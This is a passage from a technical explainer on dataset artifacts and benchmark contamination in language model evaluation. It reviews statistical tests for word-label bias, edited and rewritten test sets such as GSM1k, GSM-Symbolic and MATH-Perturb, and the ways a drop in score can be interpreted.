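With *p̂* = 0.52 and *p*₀ = 0.5,

*z* = 0.02 / (0.5/√*n*) = 0.04√*n*,

which is 1.3 for 1,000 items and 4.0 for 10,000. The usual one-sided threshold is 1.64, so the same bias is undetectable in the smaller dataset and clear in the larger one. More generally, a writer who rejects with probability *r* produces an expected *z* of about *r*√*n* / (2 − *r*). Collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias as large as before and makes it easier to detect.

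Testing many words at once requires a stricter threshold. For SNLI, the researchers tested 28,000 words with a total error rate of 1%, which requires a *z* of about 5. In the example above, a word would have to appear in about 15,400 items to reach that threshold. Many SNLI words still exceeded it, including common ones with mild biases, such as "for" and "to" in neutral pairs and "near" in entailed ones. Ranking words by the strength of their association with a label, as earlier studies had done, tends to miss such words.

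A high *z* is evidence that a bias exists, but the bias may be too small to matter. A word with a share of 0.52 raises accuracy by only 2 points on the items that contain it, though many weak cues can add up. To test whether models pick up these biases, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. Words with a high *z* for a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 points compared with words with a low *z*. The researchers warn that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

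### When edits remove an artifact

The same model gives a condition for edits to remove an artifact. Suppose researchers draw items from the biased dataset, edit them and label the results again. Consider only edited items that contain a certain word, and define two probabilities:

- *e* is the probability that the edit added the word, so that the original did not contain it.
- *s* is the probability that the edit changed the label.

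Among originals with the word, the share of positive labels is 1/(2 − *r*). Among originals without it, the share is ½, if features are independent. The originals of the edited items in question are a mixture of the two, so the share of them that were positive is

*q* = (1 − *e*)/(2 − *r*) + *e*/2.

An edited item is positive if its original was positive and the label stayed the same, or if its original was negative and the label changed. The new share of positive labels is therefore

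*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s* = ½ + (*q* − ½)(1 − 2*s*).

Substituting for *q* gives the bias that remains, measured as the distance from ½:

(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*) × *r* / [2(2 − *r*)].

The last factor is the original bias. The product is zero only if *r* = 0, *e* = 1 or *s* = ½. If *r* = 0, there was no bias to remove. If *e* = 1, every edited item that contains the word gained it in the edit, which Gardner, Merrill and colleagues consider impractical for text. The remaining option is *s* = ½, which means changing the label half of the time.

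For example, suppose 60% of the originals with a word are positive and *e* is 0.2. The table shows the share after editing.

| Share of edits that change the label (*s*) | Share of positive labels among edited items with the word |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 42% |

Changing every label nearly reverses the artifact. This is a problem if a model trains on the edited items alone, as Kaushik and colleagues' word-count classifier did. If the originals stay in the dataset, the two biases largely cancel. Mirroring reverses the bias exactly, because the options stay the same and the right answer always changes, so *e* = 0 and *s* = 1.

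Gardner, Merrill and colleagues checked the condition on two existing contrast sets. In BoolQ, the median *s* over all words was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions had a significant bias. The edited set is small, though, so mild biases could go undetected. In the IMDb reviews, every edit changed the label, and the overall spread of biases looked the same before and after editing. The formula predicts this if *e* is small, because each bias then reverses direction but stays nearly the same size.

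The derivation also assumes that *e* and *s* are independent of each other and of the words, which is rarely true of human edits. For example, the workers who edited SNLI often added "not" to make a hypothesis false. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guideline. They recommend changing about half of the labels, avoiding tying label changes to particular words, and continuing to check the statistics.

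### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words is not enough. They give a toy training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the data meet the standard for a competency problem. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then misread "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

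Balancing pairs of words too, and then longer combinations, can remove the information needed for the task along with the shortcuts. If every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, even a complete text no longer predicts its label, so there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the answer alone, but together they determine it. Adding copies with an extra symbol and the opposite answer balances the pairs and removes that information.

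The example shows less than it seems to, because a model could still solve the enlarged dataset by learning that the extra symbol reverses the answer, much as "not" does. Only balancing whole inputs makes learning impossible, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues do not propose this. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the unwanted cues and keeps enough to learn from.

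Their other objection is that some correlations are useful knowledge. People leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with likely assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn these defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky do not want models to use social stereotypes as defaults, and they accept that balancing can remove some harmful cues and improve performance on new data. But they would generally rather add examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, let models abstain when the context is unclear, and rely less on large training sets.

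This objection applies much more to training data than to tests. Testing a model on balanced data doesn't remove the useful defaults it has learned, and the results show whether it can override them when the text requires it. Similarly, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues agree that the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is useful for classifying reviews, but not for finding out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

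### Correlations that are not artifacts

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions the assumption that all correlations with single words are equally suspect. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls a label *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label.

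He shows with a small artificial grammar that invariance and correlation are separate properties. Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Correlations with sentiment can arise in three ways:

- Reviewers like some subjects more than others, so the subject predicts the sentiment.
- Positive and negative reviews use negation at different rates, so the verb predicts it.
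- Negated sentences are not exactly as common as plain ones, so the adjective usually predicts it.

Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and 10% of each use negation ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). Then 90% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive, so "delicious" fails the test for a competency problem even though the data was sampled properly. It would pass only if half of all sentences were negated, which is unlikely in real text. Even then, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse a sentence's sentiment, so a word can carry no information on its own and still affect the label.

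Eisenstein recommends removing correlations between the label and features that don't affect it, such as the subject in this example. These correlations are the least likely to hold in other data, since other reviewers may dislike pizza but are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that features that affect the label are more common in language tasks.

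Eisenstein's criterion requires someone to judge which features shouldn't matter, a judgment no statistic can replace. It also doesn't settle how to classify "not", the best-known cue in both SNLI and ARCT. Removing a negation can change the right answer, so the label is not invariant to it, yet a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" hasn't done the inference. He acknowledges that neither criterion separates negation from the adjective it modifies. He suggests that a further principle might, such as preferring features that each predict only a few labels across many tasks.

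## Altered test items for models whose training data are unknown

Re-splitting a dataset works when researchers train the model themselves, because they decide which items to train it on. A commercial language model has already been trained on much of the web, and outsiders usually can't check what its training data included. If a benchmark's questions are online, that data may include all of them, even those a researcher later assigns to a test set. Researchers can still fine-tune the model on one part and test it on the other to measure what the fine-tuning added, but they can't be sure that either part is new to the model.

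*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close variants, in a model's training data. Researchers who can't search that data can instead change the test by writing new items, rewriting old ones or altering the answer options.

### Memorised items and cues

These changes detect different shortcuts. A memorised answer helps with one item, while a cue, such as the correct option being the longest, helps with any item that contains it, including new ones. A memorised method works on variants of a familiar problem but fails when the model applies it to a problem it doesn't fit.

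| Change to the test | A model that memorised the old items | A model that uses a cue |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | Loses its advantage | Keeps its advantage if the new problems share the cue |
| Same problem, new numbers | Loses a memorised answer but keeps a memorised method | Usually keeps its advantage |
| Same problem plus an irrelevant detail | May make mistakes | Fails if the cue is that every number matters |
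| Small edit that requires a new method | Fails if it applies the old method | Fails if the cue points to the old method |
| "None of the others" replaces the right option | May notice that the right answer is missing | Loses any cue in the right option |
| Options of several questions in one list | Keeps its advantage | Loses part of its advantage |

### GSM1k, a new copy of a mathematics test

GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. Its test set has 1,319 problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a private counterpart, GSM1k.

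1. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems of a given length, measured in calculation steps, and wrote new ones of the same length without help from a language model.
2. Reviewers checked each problem, and other annotators solved it without seeing the answer. If the two answers differed, the researchers dropped the problem. After a final audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 original problems remained.
3. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

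They also tested whether the new GSM1k problems were harder than the GSM8K ones. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier.

The largest drops in accuracy on GSM1k were 8%. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 problems in each set and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, so sampling noise could explain a small drop but not the largest ones.

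A small gap doesn't prove that a model's training data were clean. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share *s* of the old problems and solves any other problem with accuracy *a*. Then

accuracy on old problems = *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*

accuracy on new problems = *a*

and the gap is *s*(1 − *a*). If the model has memorised half of the old test, the gap is 25 points when *a* is 0.5 but only 2.5 points when *a* is 0.95. Strong models gain little from memorising problems that they can solve anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for the strongest models, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and its makers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

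To test whether contamination caused the gaps, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a large gap even though it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and had almost no gap, although their published training data contain a few GSM8K problems. A gap can therefore have other causes, such as training on similar problems or choosing the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark.

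GSM1k imitates GSM8K so closely that any stylistic cue in the old problems probably exists in the new ones too. Keeping GSM1k private also protects it only temporarily, because the researchers promised to publish it by June 2025, and models trained after publication could have it in their training data.

### Problems dated after a model's cutoff

Some tests add new items from a source that keeps producing them. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, uses contest problems with known publication dates. Researchers can score a model on only the problems published after its *cutoff*, the date when its training data end, or compare its accuracy on problems published before and after that date.

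A drop in score after a model's training cutoff may mean that recent problems are harder, rather than that the model memorised earlier ones. A second model with a later cutoff can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose model A's training data end in March and model B's in December. On problems from April to November, A scores 20 points lower than on earlier problems, and B scores 5 points lower. Both groups of problems could be in B's training data, so its drop suggests that the newer ones are somewhat harder. If the change in difficulty affects both models equally, the other 15 points of A's drop could come from memorisation of the earlier problems.

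This method depends on an accurate cutoff. A company may state when the main training data end but add newer text later in training. New contest problems can also resemble old ones and may share their cues.

### GSM-Symbolic, old problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They constrained the numbers, for example by requiring divisibility, so that every answer would be a whole number. Filling each template 50 times gave 50 versions of the same 100-problem test. They also made versions that add one or two conditions to each problem, and another, GSM-NoOp, that adds an irrelevant detail.

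In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant detail |
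|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

(Two other models have exactly the same GSM-Symbolic score as their chat versions despite different scores on the originals, so the full results probably contain copying errors.)

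When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in test questions, the average score fell for 22 of the 25 models, which they take as a hint of contamination. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Memorised answers could explain this difference, since new names leave the answer the same, but new numbers can also lower scores by making the arithmetic harder.

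The researchers checked the arithmetic of one model, Gemma 2 9B, and found that 98.9% of the calculations it wrote were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes four calculations and errors are independent, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8.

Sampling noise is a stronger objection. In a reply to the paper, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) point out that the score on the 100 originals is uncertain. For a model that scores 88% on 100 problems, the margin of error is about 6 points, as large as Phi-3.5-mini's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions. The drop across so many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 originals, which may have been slightly easier than the new versions.

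Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress that scores varied from one version of the test to another, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. But if each answer independently had an 82.1% chance of being correct, the standard deviation would be 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.4 they observed. They reply that a model that understood a problem would solve every version of it, so its score should hardly vary. The variation shows that these models were inconsistent, but it is weak evidence that they had memorised the originals.

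The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large to be noise. They also suggest that models rely on a cue rather than on memorised items. School problems rarely contain numbers that the solution doesn't need, so a model can learn to use every number it sees, much as the reading models tested by Jia and Liang chose a distractor sentence that resembled the question. Most models did no better when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail.

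Some of these items are ambiguous, however. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably assume the condition matters. Without human scores on the same items, it is hard to know how much of the drop comes from such wording.

By 2024, the strongest models scored nearly as well on items with new numbers as on the original items, but adding irrelevant details still lowered their scores by 15 to 32 points. Because these scores are old, they are weak evidence about current models.

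### MATH-Perturb, edits that break the method

Changing the numbers in a problem can't show whether a model has memorised the method, because the old method still works. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore edited 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, in two ways. The *simple* edit keeps the method of solution, and the *hard* edit makes it fail. Both edits change the answer while altering as little of the text as possible. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits, and a second annotator checked each answer.

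In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the question is how likely they are to sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a fixed order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 720 ordered choices and 20 of them meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts. In about 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

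| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

Simple edits can reveal memorised answers. MetaMath 13B, an older model, scored 32.3% on problems from MATH's public training set but 7.3% on simple edits of them. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the edits, so it had probably memorised many of the training problems. The three reasoning models in the table scored almost as well on the simple edits as on the originals.

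All 18 models lost accuracy on the hard edits, most of them between 10 and 25 points. The edited problems are also harder to solve than the originals, so the drop doesn't measure reliance on a memorised method. Annotators often made them harder on purpose, for example by using numbers too large to try every case. *MATH-Perturb* and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) both note this extra difficulty.

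The errors are better evidence. Huang, Guo and colleagues read 20 failures on hard edits where the model had solved an easier version of the problem. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, such as using the old method or assuming that the old conditions still held. That would explain roughly 7 of the 16 points o1-mini lost, but the margin of error is wide because the sample is so small. They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could mislead it on the hard version.

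### Rewording questions for newer models

Rewording a question without changing its answer is a milder test. If a model has memorised the exact text, new wording may make the answer harder to recall. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies several kinds of change to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. For each kind, it reports how far scores fell under the most harmful version, averaged over the six tests.

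The most harmful paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5 by 5.7 points. Changes to individual words, such as typos and missing spaces, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use.

Paraphrasing had little effect on Claude, which suggests that the model didn't depend on exact wording. It could still have memorised the answers, since a model may recognise a familiar question in new words. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made some questions easier by standardising their language. The effect of typos is weak evidence of memorisation, because typos make text harder to read even if the question is new.

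### Replacing the right option with "none of the others"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, propose replacing the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A program can make this change to most multiple-choice questions. They tested 16 models on 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from a private set of Spanish university entrance exams. The table gives accuracy in percent for MMLU in English and the private exams in Spanish.

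| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Private exams, original | Private exams, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 93 | 79 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 72 | 60 | 77 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 84 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 89 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 77 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 68 | 10 |

On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. Sánchez Salido and colleagues see the larger drop on the public test as a sign of contamination. But the models also lost half their accuracy on questions they had almost certainly never seen, so most of the drop must have another cause.

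The average drop was larger on translations than on questions in their original language. On MMLU it was 58.4% for the Spanish translations and 56.9% for the English originals, and on the private exams it was 50.2% for the English translations and 49.8% for the Spanish originals. These averages contradict another of the researchers' claims, that models dropped less on translations, which would be less familiar.

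A better explanation for many of the errors is that models avoid the new option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that never picks "none of the others" would score zero even if it could answer every original question. The test also doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that has memorized the original answer can pick "none of the others" when that answer is missing.

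Many exam questions ask for the best available answer, so choosing the least bad option is often the right strategy. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models do this, and reports large drops from a similar change for every model tested except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. People may have trouble with the format too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) describes similar patterns in how people and language models handle such questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues list their lack of human scores as a limitation.

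They also didn't ask models to reason step by step. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were among those that lost the least, perhaps because they checked each option before answering.

### Answer pooling

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) proposes keeping the right answers but making the wrong ones harder to eliminate. The method combines the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one list, and the model has to match each question with its answer.

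For example, a passage might say who led a voyage and who paid for it. If the wrong options for "Who led the voyage?" never appear in the passage, a model can pick the only name that does. A pooled list also includes the sponsor's name, because it is the answer to another question.

With *N* questions and *M* options, and each option used at most once, the chance of guessing every answer is

(*M* − *N*)! / *M*!

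If five questions with four options each share one pool of options, and no option can be used twice, the chance of guessing all five answers is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 for separate questions. Eltahir and colleagues call the accuracy lost to pooling the *elimination credit*, because they attribute it to the ease of ruling out a question's own wrong options. Ruling out options can take knowledge, so not all of this credit comes from shortcuts.

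The researchers tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, with extended reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. The table gives results in percent for QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The last two columns show how often a model gave an answer after the researchers deleted the right one. In the first of these columns, they deleted it from a pooled list, and in the second, from a separate question with "none of these" as an option.

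| Model | Separate questions | Pooled | Pooled with unrelated wrong options | Answers anyway, pooled | Answers anyway, "none" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 98.5 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6 | 87.3 | 97.5 | 27.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3 | 74.6 | 91.3 | 67.7 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.3 | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 44.0 |
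| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 76.1 | 94.5 | 38.0 |

The gap on QuALITY has nearly closed for the strongest model, which lost 3 points. That loss is about as large as the change from grouping the questions differently, and some of the pooled questions are ambiguous. When three language models checked the questions, at least two found a second acceptable answer for 7.5% of them. The same strongest model lost 7.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

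A longer and more complicated prompt might also lower accuracy. To test this, the researchers replaced all the wrong options with right answers to questions about other passages. Every model then did at least as well as it did on separate questions, and the researchers conclude that the format does not lower accuracy. But unrelated options are so easy to reject that they could hide a drop in accuracy caused by the format.

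Another of their experiments suggests that such an effect exists. On GPQA, five models averaged 35.9% when questions were asked separately, 29.3% when they were pooled with others from the same subfield, and 31.7% when they were pooled with others from different subfields. If plausible options from related questions caused the whole drop, pooling across subfields should have removed most of it, but it removed only about a third.

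Pooling makes cues in the options less useful, because a model that can tell which options look true still has to match them to the right questions. But it doesn't detect memorised items. QuALITY dates from 2022, so models may have trained on it, and a model that remembers a question and its answer can find that answer in a longer list. A high pooled score is therefore better evidence against guessing from the options than against contamination.

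The last column of the table applies the idea of "none of the others" to newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong answer only 10.3% of the time when "none" was correct, so it doesn't avoid that option as older models did. It also chose "none" for 18.0% of the questions that still had their answer. The test in *None of the Others* can't detect this error because "none" is always correct in its altered questions.

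How often a model abstains also depends on the format. Qwen3-32B answered 99.3% of the questions whose correct answer was missing when the instructions allowed "none" but the options didn't include it, and 52.2% when "none of these" was one of the options.

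## What a drop in score does and does not show

If a model scores 90% on a benchmark and 70% on a changed version, it may have relied on a shortcut that no longer works. There are at least five other possible explanations, and each can be checked in a different way.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used a shortcut | Change the cue but not the right answer | The model's answer follows the cue |
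| The changed items are harder | Score people on both versions | Their scores fall too |
| Some new labels are wrong | Have several people relabel the items without seeing the official answers | The drop shrinks on items where they agree |
| The task has changed, for example by allowing abstention | Score the new requirement separately, or put the original items in the new format | Most errors concern the new requirement, or the original items become harder too |
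| The selection worked against one model | Rebuild the test with an unrelated filter model | The model regains its place in the ranking |
| The training data had too few relevant examples | Train the model on a few changed items | The new score rises and the old one holds |

Several of these can be true at once. A model often learns a shortcut because its training data contain few items on which the shortcut fails.

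Changing only the cue gives stronger evidence than a partial-input baseline, which shows that a cue exists but not that a model with the full input uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this check to language models that read the record of an AI agent's failed run and identify where the error occurred. It moves a cue and leaves the error in place, so any change in a model's answer must come from the cue. It also measures accuracy, because a model can depend on a cue without following it to its new position.

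Human scores are only useful if people and models answer the same items under known conditions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al.) reports that on most tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular collection of language tests, people had answered only 100 items while models answered the full test set. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where it was reported, and some human scores were majority votes while others were averages. Small samples make a drop especially hard to measure. If people answer 100 original and 100 changed items and get about 90% right on both, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points.

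### Two models with the same drop

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two options each, and a cue points to the right option in 900 of them. A changed version also has 1,000 questions, but the cue points to the right option in only 500. Models A and B both score 90% on the original and 70% on the changed version.

Model A follows the cue on half of the questions and answers the rest with 90% accuracy in every version. Model B does not use the cue but is less accurate on the changed questions. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

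| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, cue right (900) | 95 | 90 |
| Original, cue wrong (100) | 45 | 90 |
| Original, all | 90 | 90 |
| Changed, cue right (500) | 95 | 70 |
| Changed, cue wrong (500) | 45 | 70 |
| Changed, all | 70 | 70 |

Model A's accuracy on each kind of question stayed the same, and its overall accuracy fell only because the cue was wrong more often. Model B did worse on both kinds. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind therefore distinguishes the models, although with real data the questions where the cue is wrong may also be harder.

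The table doesn't show why model B did worse. Wrong labels could explain the whole drop. If a quarter of the changed questions had the wrong option marked as correct, a model that was really right 90% of the time would score

0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70%.

Relabelling the data would reveal any labelling errors. If the labels are sound and people do equally well on the original and changed versions, a lack of relevant training data becomes a more likely explanation for the drop in score.

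### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient to support the generalisation it requires. They built artificial NLI datasets that provably meet this condition, and standard neural models still failed. Natural data rarely allow such a proof. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, instead give a model a small dose of the changed items:

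1. Train the model on the original data and score it on the original and changed test sets.
2. Continue training on a few changed items that are not in the test set. Stop when accuracy on the original development data has not improved for five passes.
3. Score the model on both test sets again.
4. Repeat with different numbers of changed items, because the size of the dose may affect the result.

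They describe three possible outcomes. Most of their examples come from "stress tests" that other researchers had made by altering MultiNLI.

| Outcome | Interpretation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and the original score holds | The original training data lacked variety | Adding "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a weakness that a little exposure doesn't fix | Spelling errors, or a premise with "and true is true" added five times |
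| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because they have different artifacts | Numerical reasoning, and Jia and Liang's distractor sentences |

When either phrase was added to the hypothesis, the NLI model ESIM needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap. That is less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data.

A model that recovers quickly after retraining may still have relied on a shortcut. For example, a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would fail on examples containing "and false is not true". Retraining could teach it to drop the shortcut, or only to ignore that phrase while still misreading other negations. Testing the retrained model on negations with different wording would separate these possibilities, much as McCoy and colleagues did when they left some HANS templates out of training.

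An unchanged score is also weak evidence that a model can't learn something, since more examples or a different training procedure might work. The stopping rule uses only the original data, so training may end before the model has adapted. In one example, the lengthened premises, ESIM initially lost only 2.5 points, so it had little to regain.

The numerical reasoning results show that a changed test can have its own artifacts. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its score on MultiNLI fell substantially. It probably hadn't learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of this test correctly. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

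Training the reading model BiDAF on 400 examples with distractor sentences closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on the original SQuAD fell by about 7%. Like the model that Jia and Liang retrained, BiDAF had probably learned to ignore the last sentence. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa on questions about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered items made it more accurate on such items but lowered its scores on the original tests.

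The method is uninformative if nearly all the changed items have the same label. One of the stress tests contains only contradictions, so a model could get a perfect score on it by always answering "contradiction".

Researchers who can't fine-tune a model can put solved examples in the prompt instead. Even with such examples, most models still made errors when Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details to the questions. This makes unfamiliarity with such questions a less likely explanation for the errors, though a prompt is not equivalent to training.

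### Why passing a test is weak evidence

A changed test can show that a model relies on a particular cue, but a high score on it doesn't show that the model has the skill, because the model may use another cue that the change left intact. The number of items also limits the conclusion. If a model makes no errors that fit the shortcut on 100 items, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3%.

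Similarly, a dataset can contain artifacts even when a partial-input baseline does no better than chance on it, as Feng and colleagues showed with their code words.

They also found a less obvious pattern in the real SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. In one test item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly chose "contradiction", probably because people who face a camera in the training captions are often smiling.

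Feng and colleagues say that, with the extra word, the model solves 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. This matches the net gain of 4.5 points divided by the 29.9% of items that the hypothesis-only model missed. If the extra word also caused new errors, the model must have solved more than 15% of those items.

Some of the gain may come from real inference. In another example, the extra word is "train" and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. Feng and colleagues regard the extra word as useless to people, but a person could reasonably use it as a hint.

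A partial-input baseline is like a hypothesis test that checks for one kind of shortcut. Nobody can list every kind, so passing any number of these tests doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

### New test sets made by the original procedure

Researchers can also repeat the procedure that produced a test set, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k. This checks for a different fault, called *adaptive overfitting*. If researchers spend years choosing models by their scores on the same test set, they may favour models that happen to suit its items. A new test set can expose this but, like GSM1k, will probably contain the same artifacts as the old one.

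Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They divide the change in a model's error rate *L* into three parts. With *S* and *S*′ as the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ as the distributions they come from,

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S*′) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D*′)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*S*′)].

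The brackets contain, in order, the effect of adapting to the old test items, the effect of any difference between the distributions, and sampling noise.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Noise can't explain the ImageNet drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 new images is only about 1 point. Adaptive overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, since the models stayed in almost the same order. On CIFAR-10, the scores roughly followed

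new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

A model that scored 90% on the old test would score 79.4% on the new one, and a model that scored 95% would score 87.9%. The better model's lead grows from 5 points to 8.5, whereas it should have shrunk if it depended on the old test items. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out overfitting that affects all models equally.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the drop to slightly harder images. The paper tests this with three new test sets, all correctly labeled, built by asking at least ten crowdworkers per image whether it showed a given object. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set meant to match how often workers had selected the original images, and by 3.2 points on the set that required a selection rate of at least 70%. It rose by 2.1 points on the set of images that workers selected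 most often.

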